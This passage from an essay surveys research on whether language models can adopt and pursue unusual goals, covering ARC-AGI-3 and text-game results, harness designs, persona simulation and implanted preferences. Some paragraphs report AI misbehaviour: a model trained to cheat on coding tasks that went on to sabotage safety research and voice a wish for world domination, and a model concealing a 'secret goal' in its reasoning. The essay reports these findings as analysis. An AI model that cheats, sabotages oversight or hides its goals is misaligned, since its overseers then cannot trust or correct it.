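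Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the boss rewards theft. It steals a lunch, and the boss's approval goes up. Say this has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the boss rewards theft, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, through some coincidence. Each such theft then multiplies the odds by nine:

| Thefts followed by approval | Odds that the boss rewards theft | Probability |
|---|---|---|
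| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 10,000 | 40% |
| 5 | 59,049 to 10,000 | 86% |

An agent with no opinion about offices would be 90 per cent sure after a single theft. If the game allows only four tests, the agent that knows about offices will favour the wrong rule at the end, even though it handled every piece of evidence correctly.

In practice, an agent that finds theft unpromising may never try it, and so never see evidence to the contrary. Training by rewards has the same limitation, because it can reinforce only what a model does.

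The SciGame measurements contain no random noise, so a single contrary result can rule out Coulomb's law, however probable it seemed. Many formulas still fit the four measurements equally well, so the agent's choice among them depends on its prior, and a prior learned from textbooks favours simple exponents. Further measurements can correct this, and so can a list of candidates, because it makes the altered formula one of two options the agent considers, when it might otherwise never have thought of it.

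When the world is as people describe it, the same prior is a great advantage. It let GPT-6 Astra predict every original historical law from only four measurements, and with it an employee in a normal office wouldn't need to test whether theft leads to promotion. A model's factual knowledge misleads it when the laws are altered, but not when it has a strange objective in the ordinary world, although a prior towards ordinary plans could still mislead it there.

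### Learning over repeated games

Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games of this kind. The agent knows its goal and the available actions but has to discover the rules, over five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest. Ten of the games are fixed and repeat the same situation each time. The other ten reshuffle the characters, menus or layouts and keep the rules the same. In the table, 100 points is a reference score at or near the best possible, and the gain compares the last two or three attempts with the first two or three:

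| Player | Average score | Best attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 72.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 34.0 | 9.2 |
| People, average | 31.2 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| People, best player in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 21.6 |

Between 21 and 30 students played each game. The best models learned about twice as much as the average student. The last row looks impressive partly because it uses the top scorer in each game, chosen after the results were known. The agents improved because they remembered earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in the standard set-up, but its scores fell by 5.1 points in a simpler set-up that kept nothing between attempts.

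The strong models still did well in the strange office. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 41.5 points there, well above its average, and Kimi K3's best attempts averaged 91.7, about level with the best student. But the game also gives a bonus for stealing a lunch and then immediately using buzzwords. Li and colleagues searched the logs of 11 systems for signs of this rule and found that none of the systems had fully worked it out. A rule that requires two odd actions in the right order is less probable at the outset than a rule that requires only one of them, and few players will happen to test it.

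Reshuffling slowed some models' improvement much more than others'. Li and colleagues compared the reshuffled games with versions that never changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in the unchanging games and by 2.2 in the reshuffled ones, while Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. By the tenth round of the office game, Opus had learned to tell what a boss would reward from the objects on the boss's desk, and it scored the maximum of 137 in that round. Sonnet tested every new boss from scratch and scored 67.

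Agents often got stuck for reasons other than an overly strong prior. In GemForge, a game about combining gems, one Opus 5 run overgeneralized from a single failed combination and concluded that it should never combine gems of that grade. It then repeated a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. In Haunted Inn, another run correctly stated which guests must not stay in which rooms, but it assigned the rooms one by one and left no safe room for the last guest. This was a failure of planning, a possibility that Richens and colleagues had left open.

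Li and colleagues didn't build versions of their games with sensible rules for comparison, so their scores can't show how much the strange rules lower performance. They also give the player the goal, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover it along with the rules.

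## Games whose objective is never stated

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. The model is told in the prompt that it is playing a game and has to win, but not what winning involves. At each turn it receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and sees what changes. The only sign of success is that the level ends.

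In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that must match the one on a door. Some markers rotate the symbol and others recolour it. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player knows none of this and sees only coloured shapes.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The other 110 are hidden and harder, and their mechanics are mostly different. The Foundation uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and keeps the rest for a competition.

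### Scoring by actions

An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person who is also new to the game:

level score = (person's actions / agent's actions)²

The maximum is 115 per cent, and an unfinished level scores zero. Ten members of the public try each game, and the person in the formula is roughly the middle one among those who finished the level. If that person took 12 actions and the agent took 24, the agent was half as efficient and scores 25 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, as in this invented game with five levels:

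| Level (and weight) | Person's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 6.48 / 15, or 43 per cent, for finishing four of the five levels. The score counts every action, including those spent exploring, but does not count thinking. On level 1, the agent might have spent 30 actions finding out what the keys do and then finished in 10, as the person did. A low score can therefore mean that an agent learned slowly, even if it learned everything it needed.

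The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. It kept a game only if at least two of the game's ten players finished every level. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each game, though a typical person would not solve them all.

Among the first models tested on the hidden games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. A small neural network trained by rewards had scored 12.58 per cent in a preview competition in 2025. It learned which actions were likely to change the image and explored as widely as it could. The competition used different hidden games, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but training on a great deal of human writing had apparently not given the language models much of an advantage.

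### From half a per cent to a hundred

In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives ARC Prize's verified results on hidden games, in per cent:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
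| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, who also report that the same model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

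A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines a Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that, with both of these features, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

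In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the harness with Astra's near-perfect result. But as ARC Prize describes it, the harness supplies memory but no knowledge of any game. People playing a game can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so Astra's score with the harness is probably the fairer one to compare with the human baseline. ARC Prize found that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

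A harness designed around particular games is more suspect. In the Foundation's early tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but left it at 0 on another.

Practice could also have made the games more familiar. Keeping games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of games in the same style. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles on coloured grids. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours, which the prompt never mentioned. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how new the format was to Astra.

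### Building and checking an account of the game

In the second half of 2026, several research groups reached nearly perfect scores on the 25 public games by changing the harness. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its understanding of a game as a program, and works in a cycle:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current picture and an action and predicts the next picture.
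2. The harness replays every action taken so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. Once the program fits, the model picks a target, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches it.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction, which the model then uses to revise the program.

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent. It had scored 58.7 in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool that already let it keep notes and run programs. The older Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4 to 86.1. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and had Opus 4.8 play the ten longest games:

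| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| Notes in prose replace the program | 58.8 |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

One level of the game CN04 requires the player to fit pieces together by their connectors while one of them grows. With prose notes, the model kept going back over the rules for connecting pieces and needed 1,219 actions. With a program, it could list the possible arrangements and needed 279 actions.

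Planning mattered even when the model's knowledge was sound. On the fifth level of LS20, the version without search started with a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier transitions. It then worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete version took 65. This is a mild case of the gap between knowledge and planning that Richens and colleagues acknowledged.

Programs are not essential, however. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the game as images and lets it keep notes in ordinary language. The harness stores every frame, and the model can look back at any of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent this way, up from 40.7 in the official set-up, and took 57 per cent fewer actions than people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.1 per cent with only images and notes, 94.1 when the stored frames were added, and 99.0 when it also had a tool for reading exact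 colours.

This doesn't directly contradict Schema's result for prose notes, which came from an older model playing longer games. Both results make sense if a model mainly needs a reliable way to check its beliefs against what happened, either by running a program over past actions or by looking at old frames.

*MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines prose and code. The model writes a rulebook in plain language, including what it is unsure of, and translates it into a program. The harness accepts the program only if it reproduces every cell of every frame so far. In one game the model wrote eleven versions of the rulebook and reversed an earlier rule about the cursor because of evidence from later levels. With Opus 5, the system scored 100 per cent on the public games and took 44 per cent as many actions as people. In three games played without the rulebook, it still scored perfectly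 but took 677 actions in total instead of 617.

### How people and models explore

Success by a different route might reveal what the models lack. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to play the public games while saying aloud what they were thinking. They collected 144 successful runs by 64 people and compared them with 119 successful runs by models in Schema, VISTA and a similar harness. The table divides up the actions that served, at least in part, to gather information:

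| Why the player was exploring | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| To see what happens, with no hypothesis | 40.6 | 10.7 |
| To test a hypothesis | 49.2 | 49.0 |
| To follow up a surprise | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| A combination of these | 0.1 | 35.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people explore without a hypothesis more often than models do. The size of the difference is uncertain because some of the models' combined actions in the last row may also have begun without a hypothesis. The harnesses also encourage models to write down explicit theories, which may explain part of the difference.

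People also described the games' mechanisms more vaguely. Half of their runs included a rough description of some mechanism, such as an enemy that follows the player, compared with 14 per cent of the models' runs. One model described a patrolling enemy by five exact row numbers and a cycle of eight moves. After working out all the main mechanisms of a level, people took another 95 actions on average to finish it, and models took 49. But people had been told that detailed commentary mattered more than speed.

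The two groups were alike in other respects. Both drew analogies with things outside the game, people in about a quarter of their runs and models in about a fifth. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from Mario and dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. Models compared one game to peg solitaire and another to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle about switching off lights.

### Goals chosen by people for people

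These analogies came up even though the designers had tried to prevent them. They wanted each game to be unlike existing ones and to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning ideas that people have without special teaching. The Foundation lists the ideas it allowed:

- objects last, move as wholes and collide;
- shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected, or inside one another;
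- things may fall, bounce or keep moving;
- some objects act with intentions.

The designers excluded numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

None of this restricts what counts as winning, but the testing did. Ten people tested each game, and if fewer than two finished it, the studio sent it back to the developer to look for unclear mechanics and sudden jumps in difficulty. A win condition that made no sense to people would rarely have survived. The first level is also deliberately easy, to show the player how the game works. In the public games that researchers describe, the player has to cover targets, match a symbol, or join connectors, which are goals that any puzzle designer might choose.

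Players have to work out the designer's goal, because each level has a fixed win condition and an agent that pursued a different goal of its own would score nothing. ARC Prize says that the games reward the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear, but players set their own goals only in the sense that they choose what to try next.

Observation alone can't settle that. Zhao, Yu and colleagues give the example of a box that stops at a wall when every wall seen so far has been in column 7. "Boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" fit the evidence equally well, so the choice between them depends on the model's prior, as it did with the altered laws.

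Guessing an unstated objective is partly a matter of recognising the kinds of objectives people typically choose. Suppose a player finishes a level of LS20 by bringing a matching symbol to the door. The level may have ended because the symbol matched, because the player reached that cell, or because the player made an even number of moves. A model that learned from human text will favour the matching symbol, and it will be right because a person designed the game.

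The think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues provides some support for this. On 79 of the 83 recorded occasions when a model hadn't settled on a level's goal, it already had at least one candidate. People had a candidate on 36 of 57 such occasions. One person decided that a green endpoint was the goal well before reaching it, and headed for it.

Recognition can't explain all of the models' success, though. In the five set-ups that Liu and colleagues analysed, models correctly identified only 7 to 11 per cent of mechanisms before seeing them in action, compared with 4 per cent for people. They had to learn the rest from what happened in the game. The models' success also doesn't depend on pictures. In DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules and win conditions, the player sees only short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the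 21 public games in a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. But for each of those games, at least one person had solved it at the first attempt, so these games too had goals that people can guess.

### A win condition that nobody would guess

To remove this advantage, a designer could keep the mechanics and choose the win condition arbitrarily. In the public game AR25, the player moves black pieces, and their reflections move with them on the other side of a mirror line. The player wins by covering every yellow target. An altered version could keep the targets as decoration and end the level when each piece's distance from the mirror, in cells, equals the number of cells in the other piece. Liu and colleagues also call for games that defy familiar expectations, but they propose changing how the world works, which would leave the goal as guessable as before.

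The altered game could come in two forms:

| Win condition | The player has to guess it | The prompt states it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every target | The existing game | Tests learning the mechanics and planning |
| Match each distance to the size of the other piece | Close to hopeless for anyone | Tests the same abilities with a strange objective |

If the player had to guess the strange condition, people would fail too, so a model's failure would be weak evidence of incompetence. The useful comparison is between the two games with stated goals, which have the same mechanics. A search program could check that the two goals take about as many moves to reach. If the model still scored lower on the strange goal, the difference would be a competence gap due to the objective.

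The gap is likely to be small in games like these. Schema's search accepts any test of a predicted state as its target, and the model already uses the search to reach waypoints and set up experiments. This is close to the three-part design that has runtime orthogonality, because replacing the target would not change the program or the search.

Memento 3 also avoids the loss of information that Millidge expects from training on a single objective. Its program has to predict every cell on the screen, including cells irrelevant to winning, so it already contains much of the information that might be useful for another goal.

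Such a system can switch goals easily because its world is so small. A model can write down all the rules of AR25, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a computer can search through many arrangements. Nobody could write a program that predicts every household in the town with the open doors and the left-handed people, so the model would have to rely on a sense of relevance it learned from people with other goals.

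## Giving a language model a goal that few people hold

A harness like Schema can pass a strange win condition directly to its search. Outside such games, a language model has to get its goal from a description or from training, and this can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a prompt describes a restaurant manager whose only aim is for every spoon in the building to point north. The model might fail to take on the goal and write a manager who soon starts worrying about reviews, as managers in books do. It might take on the goal but be unwilling to pursue it, and give the spoons one careless sentence. Or it might try hard but pursue the goal badly, with a plan that leaves out the spoons in the dishwasher. Only the third failure is about competence, and most experiments measure one of the other two.

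### Motives from familiar characters

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues also explains how a language model takes on goals. In their account, a network learns to simulate characters, and post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. For instance, when Anthropic trained a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the training making a malicious character more likely, since someone who cheats may well be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the model did not express a desire for world domination, because cheating on request is weak evidence about a person's character.

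Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in a model to come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives with no human counterpart. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports answers that fit this prediction. When asked what they would do with total freedom, misaligned models said they would create chaos, accumulate personal power, dominate human society or promote fascism. However, the question itself encourages such answers, because many stories about rebellious machines centre on it.

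Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, in which the model told itself to be careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to avoid the subject, and then gave an ordinary, friendly answer. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. They think the network filled in a secret goal that was plausible for an AI character, taking it from stories about AI.

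The model only named a goal here, and only after the researchers had put the idea of a secret goal into its reasoning. It didn't plan how to produce paperclips, so the example isn't evidence about its willingness or skill. But it does suggest that a model draws on its training data for a goal when nobody gives it one. A goal missing from that data would hardly ever appear this way, so somebody would have to describe it to the model or train the model to pursue it.

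### One mechanism for many agents

Marks and colleagues call the ability to simulate characters a sort of "meta-agency", because developers can reuse it for whatever goals, beliefs and habits they choose. They expect post-training to build on this ability because it is reusable, because a human-like character could behave in the ways developers train for, and because deep learning tends to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses.

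If this mechanism works equally well for any goal, it provides the runtime orthogonality that the argument from language models depends on. But the network learned the mechanism from characters who mostly wanted ordinary things, so it may work best for ordinary goals.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism inside two models. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how much it favoured each one. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict these values. They used only the default Assistant to train the probe, but also tested it on other characters.

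One of the characters was evil, and its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe had only learned the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a slight negative correlation with the evil character's. Instead, the correlation was +0.24. In Gemma 3 27B, Gilg and colleagues also added the probe's pattern to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. The model then chose the first task about 95 per cent of the time, on average across six characters, compared with about 5 per cent when they reversed the adjustment.

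The model therefore seems to use some, but not all, of the same machinery to represent what characters with opposed preferences find desirable. This is some evidence against Heylighen's view that human values always guide a language model's answers in the background, since the network could represent harmful tasks as better when it played the evil character. The probe also tracked preferences newly introduced in a prompt, such as a love of cheese. But evil characters and cheese lovers are both familiar from human writing, and Gilg and colleagues measured which goals and tasks a character favours, not how well it would pursue them.

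Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the simulated character is the only thing in the network that has goals. They describe a range of views, which have different implications for strange objectives:

| View | Where the goals come from | What could happen with a strange objective |
|---|---|---|
| The masked alien, or "shoggoth" | The network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them | The Assistant appears to take on the objective while the network pursues something else |
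| The router | A simple mechanism learned in post-training switches between characters | The switching serves an aim that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged |
| The operating system | Only the characters have aims, and the network simulates them neutrally | The model takes on the objective as far as it can simulate somebody who holds it |

In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, a user says that a coin toss will decide the assistant's task, with heads meaning a probability problem about dice and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It made the coin come up heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Over many variants of this test, the network that had only been through pretraining typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so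 post-training had done more than give one character new preferences. Marks and colleagues explain how two views could accommodate this. On the masked-alien view, the network itself has taken on preferences like the Assistant's, and on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all their characters, as there might be if a single agent were behind them, and found no clear sign of one.

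### Opinions that don't fit the person

If a model can take on only the goals of characters it can simulate, it should struggle with unusual characters. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this with opinions. Each persona was a member of a social group who held a particular view, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. They called a persona incongruous if members of the group were less likely than other people to hold the view in Pew Research Center surveys.

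Seven models wrote short statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged whether a statement supported the assigned view or its opposite. The table shows how many supported the assigned view, in per cent:

| Subject | View with no group named | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

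The average gap between congruous and incongruous personas is 9.7 points. All three columns cover the same views, and the models could express them well enough, so the lower scores come from the combination of view and group. When a prompt named a group, the models sometimes wrote what members of that group usually think, even though the prompt called for the opposite view.

These personas aren't very unusual. According to Liu and colleagues, 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Larger models did not always do better. In the Tulu 2 family without preference training, the gap on politics was 26 points for the small model and 11 for the large one, but in Llama 2 it was about 15 points for both. All seven models are now very old, and the test measures only whether a model takes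 on a view for the length of a statement.

More recent work suggests that longer descriptions of a character don't solve the problem. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more complex personas differed less from one another, both inside the networks and in their behaviour. Some combinations of traits worked much better than others of the same size. A several-page description of the spoon-loving manager might therefore produce a more ordinary manager than a single sentence would.

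Some failures are refusals. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that a model declined to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, a character the researchers had kept in their test because such people exist. Post-training may be responsible for much of this. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that post-training makes a model fluent at being a helpful assistant and bad at being anything else. Six-year-olds and struggling students are not rare in human writing, but according to the paper, a model playing either one drifts back to articulate, knowledgeable answers.

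### Familiar villains

Villains help to separate rarity from the effects of post-training, because fiction is full of selfish and malicious people. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other models then rated how faithful each performance was, taking off points for every inconsistency. The table also shows how common each kind of character was in the much larger collection from which the 800 came:

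| Kind of character | Share of the collection (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6 | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3 | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5 | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6 | 2.62 |

The largest drop in scores is between flawed heroes and egoists, both of which are common. If rarity were the main cause of low scores, egoists should have scored at least as well as paragons, and villains far worse than egoists. The collection is only a rough guide to what the models saw in pretraining, but the pattern fits Yi and colleagues' explanation that safety training suppresses selfish and manipulative behaviour. The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle scheming with open aggression.

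Yi and colleagues didn't test any models from before safety training, so they haven't isolated the cause. If their explanation is right, a model can fail to take on a very familiar goal because its developers trained it not to. Any comparison between ordinary and strange goals therefore has to use harmless strange ones, or it will partly measure the effect of safety training.

### Odd preferences from training

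Developers can also train a preference into a model's weights, so that it no longer depends on a prompt. Researchers call a model with an implanted trait a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes three kinds, mainly based on a small open model with a billion parameters. One treats eight false claims about baking cakes as true, another favours Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third mentions submarines when discussing military subjects.

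Few people have a fixation on submarines, but this trait is much closer to a habit than to a goal, because it consists of a trigger and a reaction. Unlike the habit, a goal about submarines would require the model to plan, either by steering other conversations towards military matters or by holding back when mentioning submarines now would spoil a better chance later.

Implanting a trait can also damage the rest of the model. Wang and Bau (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, criticise the usual practice of training these models for the target behaviour alone. They re-examined two published collections and found that the models had become substantially worse at conversation. In their own set of models, preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, changed the original model less than training it to imitate sample answers did.

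*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training a model on text written by a different model can make it less capable. So if a model became less capable after being trained to have a strange preference, the preference itself might not be the cause. A fair test would implant an ordinary preference and a strange one by the same method and compare the losses in capability. The same paper reports that training on the reason for a behaviour made the behaviour generalise better, and that later, harmless training could erase an implanted behaviour without reducing capability. The second result is slight evidence that a model's skills don't depend on a particular implanted trait, although the evidence would be stronger if the trait had been a goal that the model planned for.

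### Preferring an outcome and working for it

Models also have preferences that nobody gave them on purpose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out their choice. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate, and explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which the researchers couldn't explain by training objectives.

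A model with no interest in spoons might therefore put little effort into arranging them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. Rankings derived from these choices predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the main test, the prompt said that the sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the model's entry won.

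Three judge models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written under the first condition, leaving out ties:

| First condition | Second condition | First preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning brings about an outcome the model ranked high | Winning brings about one it ranked low | 51.2 |
| The prompt urges the model to do well | No such encouragement | 76.8 |
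| The prompt calls the model world-class | The prompt calls it skilled | 61.2 |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | Winning funds nothing | 40.5 |

Models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, although they could do better work when the prompt asked for it. If effort depends mainly on the instructions, a model could work well toward a strange objective even if it is indifferent to the outcome. Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, which again suggests using harmless objectives in tests. However, the models' task in this experiment was always to write something ordinary, and the outcome was only a consequence of winning. We can't assume the same result when a model has to plan for the strange outcome itself.

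*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about how a goal is worded. In its experiment, five models rated their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. They gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion. The ratings correlated with how well the models then did (0.33). Some of that correlation may reflect skill, because the ratings rose with how well the models thought they had mastered a task. But telling a model that a task was meaningless or that its effort would make no difference lowered its performance, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects. A prompt that presents an objective as pointless could therefore produce worse work for reasons unrelated to how unusual the objective is.

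### Choosing which goals to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own goals, whereas researchers chose them in the work discussed so far. In their alchemy game, a player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by adding two or four ingredients in the right order. The player learns only whether the attempt worked. After some practice, the player has 144 attempts and may choose any potion each time. Some recipes have parts in common, so learning one can help with another. At the end, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes the player can work out from the others.

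The researchers compared 175 people with five models, which each played 50 times. People gradually explored and learned different recipes, and they differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Step-by-step reasoning and telling two of the models to act like the university students in the original study each helped only a little. The conclusions held when the researchers replaced the potions and ingredients with made-up words.

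Nobody paid the people extra for learning recipes, so they seem to have wanted to learn them for their own sake. A model that keeps brewing the one potion it knows succeeds every time, which would make sense if its goal were to give as many correct answers as possible. Models may have picked up that goal from training on questions with right answers, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Either way, training on human writing did not give these models the human habit of choosing varied goals. The study measures which goals a model takes on when free to choose, not how well it would pursue an unusual goal it was assigned.

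### Distracted by a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring skill. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to walk through a maze to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole maze in view. The model did equally well when they rotated or mirrored the maze or swapped its start and goal. In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and got through.

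They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts and reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

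In the games and stories that people write, a key is nearly always there for a reason. The model appears to have applied this pattern to a maze where the key had no use, although Arghal and colleagues didn't test whether the habit came from human writing. The mistake did little harm, but it shows that shared subgoals, which usually help with strange objectives, can also hinder them. A model might collect money, allies or information because plans normally require them, even when they don't help with its current objective.

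### The same blocks, a different objective

Arghal and colleagues used an ordinary goal throughout, as did Everitt and colleagues in their block-building tests. However, the method that Everitt and colleagues devised could compare an ordinary goal with a strange one, because it adjusts for what a model is able to do. For the highest-tower task, they estimate the best score a model could reach in three steps:

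1. They record how far off the model's height estimates are when measuring a block is its only task.
2. They simulate a builder that sees the blocks with errors of that size and always picks the pair that looks tallest.
3. They average the true heights of the towers that this builder would make.

To test a strange objective, we would only need to change what the simulated builder looks for in the second step. Suppose there are four blocks, with heights of 5, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. The ordinary objective is the highest tower of two blocks. The strange one is to make the difference in height between the two blocks in the tower match the difference between the two left on the table as closely as possible. If the tower contains 5 and 10, the differences are 5 and 2, so the mismatch is 3 centimetres. The best possible mismatch is 1. In this table, the random results follow from the heights and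 the others are invented:

| Objective | Random choice | Full use of abilities | Actual result | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tower | 14.5 cm high | 17.8 cm | 17.5 cm | 0.91 |
| Closest match between differences | 1.67 cm off | 1.10 cm off | 1.40 cm off | 0.47 |

The strange objective might be harder because it depends on all four blocks and small errors matter more. The simulation accounts for this, since measurement errors also lower the score for full use of abilities. The drop from 0.91 to 0.47 would therefore have some other cause. Everitt and colleagues found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across their tasks, so a drop this large would be unusual.

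To find the cause, the researchers could also test whether the model understands the objective. They would show it pairs of finished arrangements with all the heights written out and ask which one meets the objective better. If it often chose wrongly, it hadn't properly understood the goal. If it chose correctly but measured the blocks less often than it did for the highest tower, it was probably unwilling to make the effort. If it understood the goal and measured just as carefully but still picked poor pairs when building, the problem would be skill at planning for this objective, which is the competence gap that matters most here.

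Another of their tests could measure persistence. A model has to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapses partway through, and the model can then start again or give up. To see whether it gives up sooner on strange goals, researchers could give it an ordinary reason for building the tower in some runs and a strange one in others.

### Alien motives that generalise well enough

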